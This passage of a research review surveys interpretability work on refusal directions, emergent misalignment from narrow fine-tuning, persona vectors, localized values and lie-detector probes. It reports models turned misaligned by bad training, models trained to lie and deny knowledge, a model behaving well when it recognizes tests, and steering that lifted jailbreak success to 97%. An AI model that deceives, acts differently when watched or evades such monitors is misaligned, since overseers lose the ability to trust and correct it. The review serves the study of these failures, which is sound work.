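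Despite these differences, adding any of the directions raised refusal rates in much the same way, for both harmful and harmless requests. At the steering strengths for which Joad and colleagues give full results, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything. This could hide differences between the directions, but weaker steering showed a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The directions differed most clearly in the wording of the replies. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced replies about not being human, and the one for incomplete requests produced brief expressions of confusion. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result in Gemma 2, where steering changed the vocabulary of refusals but not the decision to refuse.

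A possible reason is that all eleven kinds of refusal share a small core of sparse autoencoder features, while many other features appear in only one or a few kinds. Each direction is a different mixture of the core and some specialized features. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly compares safety refusals with refusals based on a lack of knowledge, and separates what they share from what is specific to each type.

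No single direction accounted for every refusal in any of the three models. With the direction for safety refusals removed, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, impossible or humanizing requests. The 2024 result therefore holds for a large shared part of refusal, but not all of it.

### What the refusal signal depends on

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the refusal direction in the open model OLMo-3-7B is compact but has many sources. The most important attention head provides 12% of the heads' total effect and the top ten provide 45%, but it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP layers supply 38% of the overall refusal signal. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that some components can also work against the refusal direction, as two MLP layers do in Qwen3-4B.

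Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information the signal depends on by taking pairs of similar requests with opposite moral judgements and patching moral information from one into the other, a few directions at a time. The table shows what share of the full patch's effect each partial patch reproduced.

| Moral directions patched | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
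| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Wider patches kept changing the model's moral judgement, but their effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends mainly on a cue that the request is harmful, and much less on the other moral information the model uses to judge right and wrong. The test used only 42 pairs, too few to establish the size of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar test gave 85% for refusal and 79% for judgement, so refusal there seems to draw on much more of the moral information, and the same kind of intervention can work through different mechanisms in different models.

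### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow bad training makes a model behave badly in general.

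In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Most of the misalignment disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the effect.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model fine-tuned on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o:

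1. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to record activations at a middle layer, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most.
3. They steered the original model towards each feature. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, and checked that steering misaligned models away from these features made them behave better.

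The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Most of the others have to do with sarcasm or fiction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, including some who would give bad advice. Strengthening such a character would be an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but it would also bring in the character's other habits. Training on just 200 good examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

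The toxic persona feature also helped to predict misalignment. Its activity rose more during fine-tuning in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. This is partly expected, because Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they rose in nine of the misaligned models, but it also held for models trained on subtler errors and on insecure code. Tests that mixed good and bad training examples are more convincing, because the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while behavioural tests first detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

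Even so, "toxic persona" only partly describes these models. Steering towards it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering towards a feature for satire did increase factual errors. Different training data also led to different patterns of bad behaviour, none of which matched the effect of any single feature.

### How much of the model changes

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Only 7% to 27% of the features changed their average activation at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. But even in the smallest lists, which contain about 131,000 features, 7% is still roughly 9,000 features.

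Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment. Vetter and colleagues picked about 30 of these features per model whose descriptions did suggest a connection, and a fifth of those produced misalignment when used for steering. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which is active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features that had also changed a lot had almost no effect, so a feature's meaning helped predict whether steering with it would cause misalignment.

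A feature's rank by how much its activation had changed was unrelated to how well it worked for steering. A localization study that ranked features by this change would therefore have selected a different set of features from one that tested their effects. The features that were strongest at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also did not reliably reverse it.

### Persona vectors

Researchers can also find such directions without a list of features. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice. They find each vector by comparing answers that show the trait with answers that lack it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes their finding that the distance fine-tuning moves a model along such a vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model shows afterwards. The vectors can also flag suspicious data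 before training. Some of that data looks fairly harmless. For example, fine-tuning on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more "evil" by this measure.

Nadaf used a related method to test whether bad training draws on something already in the model. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code. The subjects' sets of directions overlapped by 51% on average, compared with less than 0.1% for random sets, so the model seems to represent recklessness similarly across subjects.

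Two experiments then tested whether these shared directions affect misalignment. Adding them to the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector had no such effect. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate from 27.7% to zero. When Nadaf removed random directions instead, the rate was 27.5%.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because the model also stopped learning the bad advice and so had nothing bad to generalize. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish removing misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character. The first experiment doesn't have this problem. It shows that the directions could produce misalignment before any bad training, though not whether they came from the model's original training or its later training as an assistant.

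Bad training might also work by moving a model away from its usual character rather than towards a bad one. Christina Lu and colleagues (2026) identified a direction for the assistant character that chat models normally play, which they call the assistant axis. Vetter and colleagues found that bad fine-tuning weakens features for the assistant's identity and for refusal, and that strengthening weakened features can restore good behaviour. Nadaf's directions overlap with the assistant axis (average cosine 0.57), but removing only the part of them at right angles to the axis still prevented all misalignment, so a loss of the assistant character is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that bad training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

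### When the intervention backfires

Whether fine-tuning uses such a direction depends on how it changes the weights. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, while LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small addition. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The figures for code are averages over four runs, and those for medical advice come from one run.

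| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small LoRA addition has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing bad persona instead. Full fine-tuning can learn the separate skill. Bad medical advice is already so close to general misalignment that either method produces it. Increasing the capacity of the LoRA addition lowered the rate for code from 10.4% to 1.3%, which supports this explanation, though the larger additions also fitted the training data better. Smaller models in the same family showed no such trend.

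They then intervened during training on a direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers. In one setting they removed the direction from the activations, and in the other they steered away from it by subtracting a fixed amount. They compared the effect on misaligned answers with the effect of the same intervention using a random direction.

| Setting | No intervention | Misalignment direction | Random direction |
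|---|---|---|---|
| Code, LoRA, 32B, direction removed | 4.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Medical, full, 7B, steering away | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Medical, full, 32B, steering away | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The figures in the first row come from one run, and two further runs gave a similar pattern. The others summarize three runs each. (Nadaf quotes the rise in the 7B model as 24% to 51%, which was the result of a single run.)

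The LoRA and full fine-tuning settings also differ in their training data and type of intervention, so the results don't establish that the direction is harmful under LoRA and protective under full fine-tuning. The type of intervention could matter a great deal. Suppose that fitting the data takes a value of 2 along the direction, and researchers subtract 4 throughout training. The model has to learn a value of 6 to compensate, and it keeps that value when they stop subtracting. If researchers instead remove the direction, the value stays at zero whatever the weights are, so learning a higher value would not improve the fit.

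The same reasoning would explain why Chen and colleagues could prevent a trait by adding its persona vector during training, since that leaves the model with less to learn. Drake and Eberstadt also think the model compensates, but they emphasize the data more. They see the persona as a dispensable shortcut for learning insecure code but as part of the solution for medical advice. Nadaf's experiment counts somewhat against this, because removing the directions prevented misalignment even when the training data was openly bad advice. But Nadaf used LoRA, so the result doesn't show what would happen under full fine-tuning.

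### One persona or several?

Removing a direction found in one misaligned model sometimes fails to reduce misalignment in another, which suggests that not all emergent misalignment depends on one direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment, but removing the code model's direction from the medical model increased it. Drake and Eberstadt got a milder version of this result in Qwen. Removing a medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction did not reduce it.

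Researchers have obtained conflicting measurements of how similar the directions are. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found that fine-tuning shifted their activations in nearly the same way, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions based on the models' misaligned answers and found little overlap. The highest cosine similarity was 0.27, between code and medical advice, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12.

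Some of this conflict may come from the choice of coordinates. Activations vary far more along some axes than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. When Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the axes to correct for this, the cosine between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The number of misalignment directions therefore depends partly on how it is measured, as does the number of neurons that share a feature.

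### Levers without mechanisms

A direction can produce misalignment without being the one a misaligned model relies on. Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector from a model that had received no bad training. Adding it caused misalignment in all three models they tried. But removing it from the model trained on bad medical advice left 27% of the answers misaligned, compared with 10% when they removed that model's own direction. The comparison is imperfect because the persona vector had its largest effect in the last layer, where removing it interferes directly with the output.

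Removing Nadaf's directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The rest may have reached the output by other routes. As with facts, knowing where an intervention works did not show which weights to edit. Three attempts to edit the misalignment out of the weights failed, and after one of them about 97% of the persona directions had formed again. Blocking weight changes along these directions during training made almost no difference, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the block.

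It is also unclear what in the training data activates the persona. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the features that cause misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The form of the text or its machine-written style therefore seems to matter as well as its subject.

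Researchers know at least part of the mechanism behind refusal in one or two models, including many of the heads that produce the signal and some of the information it depends on. For emergent misalignment, they have effective interventions and a plausible explanation in terms of characters, but they have not traced how a prompt activates a persona feature or how the feature then changes the answer. Wang and colleagues write that understanding this may require a circuit-level investigation.

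## Are values and honesty spread through the whole model, and must they be?

Having a value here means tending to act in a certain way across many situations. An honest model avoids saying what it believes to be false, whether the subject is history or its own mistakes, and whether or not anyone has told it to be honest. Being honest differs from representing the word "honesty", which a model needs in order to define it, and from recognizing honesty in text someone else wrote. A skilled con artist can do both without being honest. Finding the parts of a model that recognize honest answers therefore doesn't locate whatever makes its own answers honest.

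### Attention heads for six values

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe on every attention head in six Llama, Qwen and Yi models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The probes classified questions paired with pre-written answers as harmless or harmful, honest or dishonest, and likewise for helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In Qwen3-8B, probes on fewer than 3% of heads exceeded 0.8 accuracy for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. The probes could detect complexity and verbosity from more heads.

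This part of the study tests recognition, because the models had not written the answers. To test behaviour, Ma and colleagues ablated, for each property, the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes, and had another language model judge the damaged model's answers. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that had each property.

| Property | Intact | Random 15% ablated | Top 15% ablated |
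|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The selected heads mattered significantly more than random ones in all six models for honesty, helpfulness and coherence, and in four of the six for harmlessness. These heads clearly contribute more than most, but that doesn't show that the traits are localized in them.

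The number of heads is one reason for caution. In Llama 3.1 8B, 15% is about 154 heads, roughly 30 times as many as the five whose removal halved the same model's maths score. Ablating the top 10% lowered helpfulness only from 0.85 to 0.71, and most of the drop came when the next 5% were also ablated, which took it down to 0.34. Ma and colleagues also didn't test whether the selected heads are sufficient without the others.

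The sets of heads for different values overlap heavily. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness and honesty have about 154 heads each and share 95 of them, while two random sets of that size would share about 23. Ablating the heads for harmlessness, honesty or helpfulness also lowered the scores for the other two, though a value's own heads usually mattered most. Within the shared heads, the directions for harmlessness and honesty are nearly at right angles (94° on average), so the model may represent the two values separately even though whole heads don't separate them. Ma and colleagues' mathematical argument for combining values assumes that the values share few heads, which doesn't fit these figures.

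Some of the drop in the scores may come from general damage. A judge is unlikely to call an answer helpful or coherent if the model can no longer write properly, and in a harmful answer that Ma and colleagues print as an example, the ablated model repeats the same sentences. They tried to rule this out by measuring how well four of the models predicted ordinary text. The results were identical to two decimal places whether they masked the selected heads, random heads or none. That is hard to reconcile with the random lesions that lowered Llama 3.1 8B's honesty score by a third, so the masking may not have taken effect in that test. A better control would also draw the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, since the heads for harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness are mostly in the middle of the network.

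The ranking of heads also depends on how the human ratings are labeled. For coherence, Ma and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the ratings into good and bad, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.24. Ablating the heads from one ranking lowered coherence to 0.22, while ablating those from the other raised it slightly, to 0.85.

The test for honesty was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to an earthworm cut in half. A model that wrongly believes both halves will live isn't being dishonest when it says so. The lesion may have damaged the model's knowledge or its care with facts, rather than a tendency to say what it believes.

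Verbosity and complexity look diffuse because many heads carry information about them and ablation hardly changes them. But damaged models often repeat themselves, and a judge could count repetition as verbosity. The verbosity score was also close to its maximum before ablation. So the result doesn't show whether these properties depend on many heads or whether the test would have missed any loss.

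The study shows that heads contribute unevenly to several values. "Sparse" fairly describes what the probes found in Qwen3-8B, but the lesions removed at least five times as many heads as that finding covers.

### Values with and without a prompt

A model might express a value because of its training or because a prompt tells it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared the two using ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, power and security. They gave models 26,334 real user queries, once without an instruction and once with a prompt such as "You value Stimulation". Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average activations between answers that did and answers that didn't gave an "intrinsic" direction for the condition without the instruction and a "prompted"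 direction for the condition with it.

The two directions partly overlap. In a simplified example, if the intrinsic direction is (3, 1) and the prompted one is (3, −1), they share the axis (1, 0) and differ only along (0, 1). Han and colleagues separated the real directions in a similar way and tested the parts by steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, the intrinsic directions raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and the prompted directions raised them by 2.21. After the researchers removed the part of each direction that lay along the other, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62. When the model answered the same questions in its own words, both kinds of direction lost about half their effect.

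The shared part seems to capture what the values mean. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. The shared axes roughly reproduced this arrangement, but the axes of difference didn't. The shared axes could still reflect knowledge about human values rather than a disposition of the model. A test using text-based games is more relevant because it measures the model's choices. Steering towards power made the model seek power and break ethical rules more often, and steering towards benevolence had the opposite effect.

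What prompting adds is largely unrelated to values. Han and colleagues subtracted each of the ten intrinsic directions from its prompted counterpart and found that the differences pointed in similar directions (average cosine 0.48). When they steered Llama 3.1 8B along the average difference, the success rate of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark. They conclude that this direction increases compliance with instructions. A study that locates a value by prompting for it may therefore partly locate compliance.

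These directions are compact in the same limited sense as the ones for refusal. A single direction at one layer gives control, but many MLP neurons write to it. We can't tell from the study how many of those neurons matter, because the researchers chose in advance what share to keep.

### Consistent preferences

If a model has values, its choices should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number for how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is

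Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(0.8), or 79%.

Larger models fit this description better. One measure is how often a model's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the activations, with greater accuracy in larger models.

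One variable or a thousand separate habits could produce the same coherent ranking, so we can't infer location from coherence alone. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a compact cause. A probe trained on the choices that Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B made between tasks yielded a direction that predicted the models' preferences, and steering along it changed their choices. A probe trained on the usual assistant character also predicted what the models preferred when playing other characters, and steering along its direction affected the choices of every character tested. Characters with different tastes therefore share some of this preference information.

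It is less clear that the measured preferences are dispositions. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured stated preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty describe their later actions substantially better than stated preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

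*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. A direction that predicts how a model ranks options may be compact, but it isn't the location of a value if those rankings don't guide what the model does.

### Why lie detectors fail on new lies

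Honesty has a clearer definition than most values, which makes it a better test. A model lies if it asserts something it believes to be false. Researchers usually look for lies by training a probe on pairs of honest and deceptive answers. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

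Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then compared two kinds of lying. In one, a prompt induced the model to lie about trivia it knew, and in the other, they trained models to hide something. For example, one model had learned to treat the user as female, so it used feminine forms when translating into French, but it denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning, which the probes didn't use, showed that it knew the truth. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed as honest, so chance is 0.5.

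| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

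Part of the failure came from a badly placed threshold. For the first probe in the table, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, fell from 0.91 to 0.75. That is still well above chance, so the probe carried some information about trained lies. The probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make a model hide the user's gender, the first probe was again near chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 there, which suggests that training caused its decline.

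The explanation may be that honesty is too spread out for a single direction to capture, or that the probes learned the wrong thing. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation in the hardest part of the Liars' Bench benchmark, where models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. The benchmark's own probe had an AUROC of 0.12 there for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

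Al Zami and colleagues first tried directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest characters. Adding characters who deny what they know improved the ranking, mainly because the new direction responded to the wording of a denial. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply was a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. When the researchers compared only lies and honest answers with the same wording, their three main character-based directions did no better than random ones in Llama and Qwen.

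They then built a direction for knowledge. They asked 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denial after each so the wording of the reply couldn't separate them. This direction distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. But none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested caught at least half of the lies in any model when limited to flagging 1% of honest answers.

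*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an even clearer case of a misleading probe. If a model tells the truth in every training example, the true answer is always the answer it is about to give, so a probe can't learn to tell the two apart. Truth probes trained only on such examples had an AUROC near zero when the model lied, meaning they almost always ranked false answers above true ones. Probes trained on both truthful and deceptive examples had an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer, even for a model that had learned to answer falsely because it was rewarded for doing so. A single probe could therefore recover the information. But the setting is artificial, and the probes needed examples of the model deceiving, which a developer may not have.

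Different lies may also leave different traces. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over earlier probes, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the probes after seeing the results. The choice of instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance.

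These results fit a model with several compact variables at least as well as one in which honesty is spread throughout. A lie is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it asserts, so a detector may need to read at least two things. The belief could be about anything the model knows, and its representation may depend on the subject. If there is a step that compares the belief with the assertion, it could still be small, but none of these studies looked for one. Cooney and colleagues suggest probes that use several layers at once. If those detected new kinds of lies much better than the best single-layer probe trained on the same examples, that would be evidence that the relevant information is spread over layers.

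### Must a broad disposition have many parts?

The simplest argument that values must be distributed is that, by definition, they apply across many subjects. Honesty applies to medicine, history and a model's own mistakes, and a model handles these subjects with different parts, so honesty must involve all of those parts.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a disposition can have a compact cause. A thermostat keeps a building at 20 degrees in all weather, and its setting is a single number. Similarly, two attention heads let a model continue any repeated pair of tokens. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the empirical premise that the model relies on different internal variables in different situations. The directions for preferences between tasks, for refusal and for misalignment count against that premise.

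Researchers could test the premise for honesty by finding a few directions using some kinds of situation and then changing those directions in others. If this made the model more or less honest everywhere, without affecting its knowledge or fluency, the premise would be false. If every new kind of situation needed its own directions, even when researchers used the best ones they could find, honesty would be distributed in a way that matters. The failures of lie detectors are only weak evidence for the second outcome, because they show problems with reading honesty from the model, not with controlling it, and many of the probes had learned something other than honesty.

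The thermostat also shows the limits of this reply, because its compact setting does nothing without a sensor, wiring and a boiler. A model with a single variable for honesty would still need other parts to work out its beliefs and to turn the variable into a suitable sentence. Researchers would have found a way to control honesty, but most of the mechanism might still be spread out.

### Does varied training create many routes?

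The way models acquire values may also create many overlapping routes to the same behaviour. Developers train a model on a very large number of varied examples of good behaviour, and each example can strengthen whichever route happens to produce the right answer. Self-repair shows that models do contain backups. Overlapping routes would also produce the gradual decline in helpfulness that Ma and colleagues saw as they ablated more heads.

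But training can also reuse a variable that already exists. This seems to happen in emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice strengthens a character the model could already represent. Varied training might favour reuse, because every example strengthens a variable that helps with all of them, while only some examples strengthen a mechanism that works for a single subject.

Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training copies of a model to be honest about one subject, ten subjects or a hundred, and counting how many routes they have to remove together before the honesty disappears. If the redundancy argument is right, the count will rise with the number of subjects; a flat or falling count would refute it. None of the studies above varied the training in this way, and the evidence from emergent misalignment is limited because it comes from narrow training applied to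 a finished model.

Even if the argument is right, a mechanism can be redundant without being diffuse. For example, researchers have individually identified GPT-2 small's name mover heads and their backups. Redundancy makes a mechanism harder to find, but ten copies of a simple mechanism would be no harder to understand than one.

### The argument from complexity

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, makes the most general argument, which applies to far more than values. It compares AI models to the weather and the brain, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and psychologists don't add up the contributions of neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a file of several terabytes to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They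 argue that a summary would also lose the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Models often keep much of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and this suggests to them that the organization of the parts matters more than any part alone.

The point about file size is weaker for a single value than for a whole model. Most of those terabytes presumably store facts and skills, and an explanation of why a model tells the truth needn't include everything it knows. When a model's behaviour survives the loss of a layer, that is good evidence of redundancy. But every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction written in one layer can remain available to later ones even if a layer in between is removed.

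The argument is hard to test as a statement about all complex systems, because a defender can always say that any system that has been explained was a simple one. But researchers could test the claim about rare cases by writing a short account of when a model is honest and using it to forecast the model's behaviour in common and unusual situations. If the forecasts were about as accurate in unusual situations as in common ones, the claim would be wrong for honesty. The chess network's preference for safe moves, which misleads it in rare positions, is an example of what Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind.

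Instead of mechanistic interpretability, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Utility Engineering*, which uses probes to predict preferences from such patterns. This approach works best if values are spread over many neurons but can be represented compactly as directions in the model's activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with mechanistic interpretability researchers mainly about whether anyone can explain what produces those directions, and whether anyone needs to.

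In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues that full explanations are not needed. The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, obtained from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction was useful even though their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete. In a talk on the same change of strategy, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda added that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

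People who make this reply concede much of the argument from complexity, but they deny that safety has to wait for a full explanation. Google DeepMind says that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach, partly because self-repair makes the results of lesions hard to interpret, though it doesn't rule out success with more time. The premise that safety doesn't have to wait is also empirical, and it would fail if monitors built on partial understanding stopped working in the situations where developers most need them.

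Whether it fails depends on what people want from a monitor. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one useful tool among several, from a strong hope, that they can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". The weak hope remains plausible given their results, but current methods are far from achieving the strong one. A fuller explanation might help with the strong hope by showing which variable a probe should read and when the probe will mislead, but Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss.

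## Does training a model to localize its skills make it easier to interpret?

Arithmetic and honesty differ in far more than how localized they are, so comparing them can't show whether localization makes a skill easier to explain. A better test would be to train two equally capable models that differ only in how localized one skill is, and see which model people can explain more fully. Researchers do not seem to have run quite that experiment. Several groups have trained networks to keep skills apart or to use few connections, but most then measured whether they could remove a skill, not whether anyone understood it better.

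### Parity tasks and a penalty on whole neurons

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studies small networks that learn several tasks at once. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. The first few digits are switches, one for each task, and the rest are data, with three separate digits for each task. When a task's switch is on, the network has to give the parity of its data digits, which is 1 if they contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. When several switches are on, the answer is the parity of all those tasks' data digits together. For example, if task A's digits are 1, 0, 1 and task B's are 1, 1, 1, the answer is 0 for A, 1 for B, and 1 for the two combined, because the six digits contain five ones.

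The networks learned six simple tasks and two combinations, one of the first three tasks and one of the last three. The combinations share no data digits, so a network could handle them with separate neurons. To find out whether it did, Michaud and colleagues ablated each neuron and measured how much this changed the loss on the first combination. They then removed as many of the least important neurons as they could while still being able to restore that combination with a little retraining. Often they could restore some of the second combination too, so the two skills had been sharing neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and in some networks pruning for one skill permanently removed the other.

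These networks would suit the missing experiment well, because they share the same task and training and differ only in their degree of entanglement. But Michaud and colleagues tested how well the networks could be pruned, and did not compare how easy they were to explain.

They also tried to concentrate a skill on purpose. They trained the networks further on the first combination alone, and added λR to the loss, where λ was 0.001 and

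R = the sum over all neurons of √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …).

The w's are a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias. R is a group-sparsity penalty known as the group lasso. Suppose the network needs one weight of 3 and one of 4. If both belong to the same neuron, R is √(9 + 16) = 5, but if they belong to different neurons, R is 3 + 4 = 7. A sum-of-squares penalty would be 25 in both cases. The group lasso therefore favours using a few neurons and setting the weights of the rest to zero.

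After this training, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons without losing the first combination, but they could not restore the second at any level of pruning. The penalty can therefore concentrate one skill while erasing another. Because the network was no longer being trained on the second skill, the result doesn't show that two skills can exist side by side in separate neurons.

Training a separate network for each skill would also localize it, but a network trained on one skill alone doesn't always learn it. In a harder version of the task, a combination involved 16 data digits. None of the 40 networks trained on the combination alone learned it, while 27 of the 40 that also trained on its four simple parts did.

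### Choosing where a network learns

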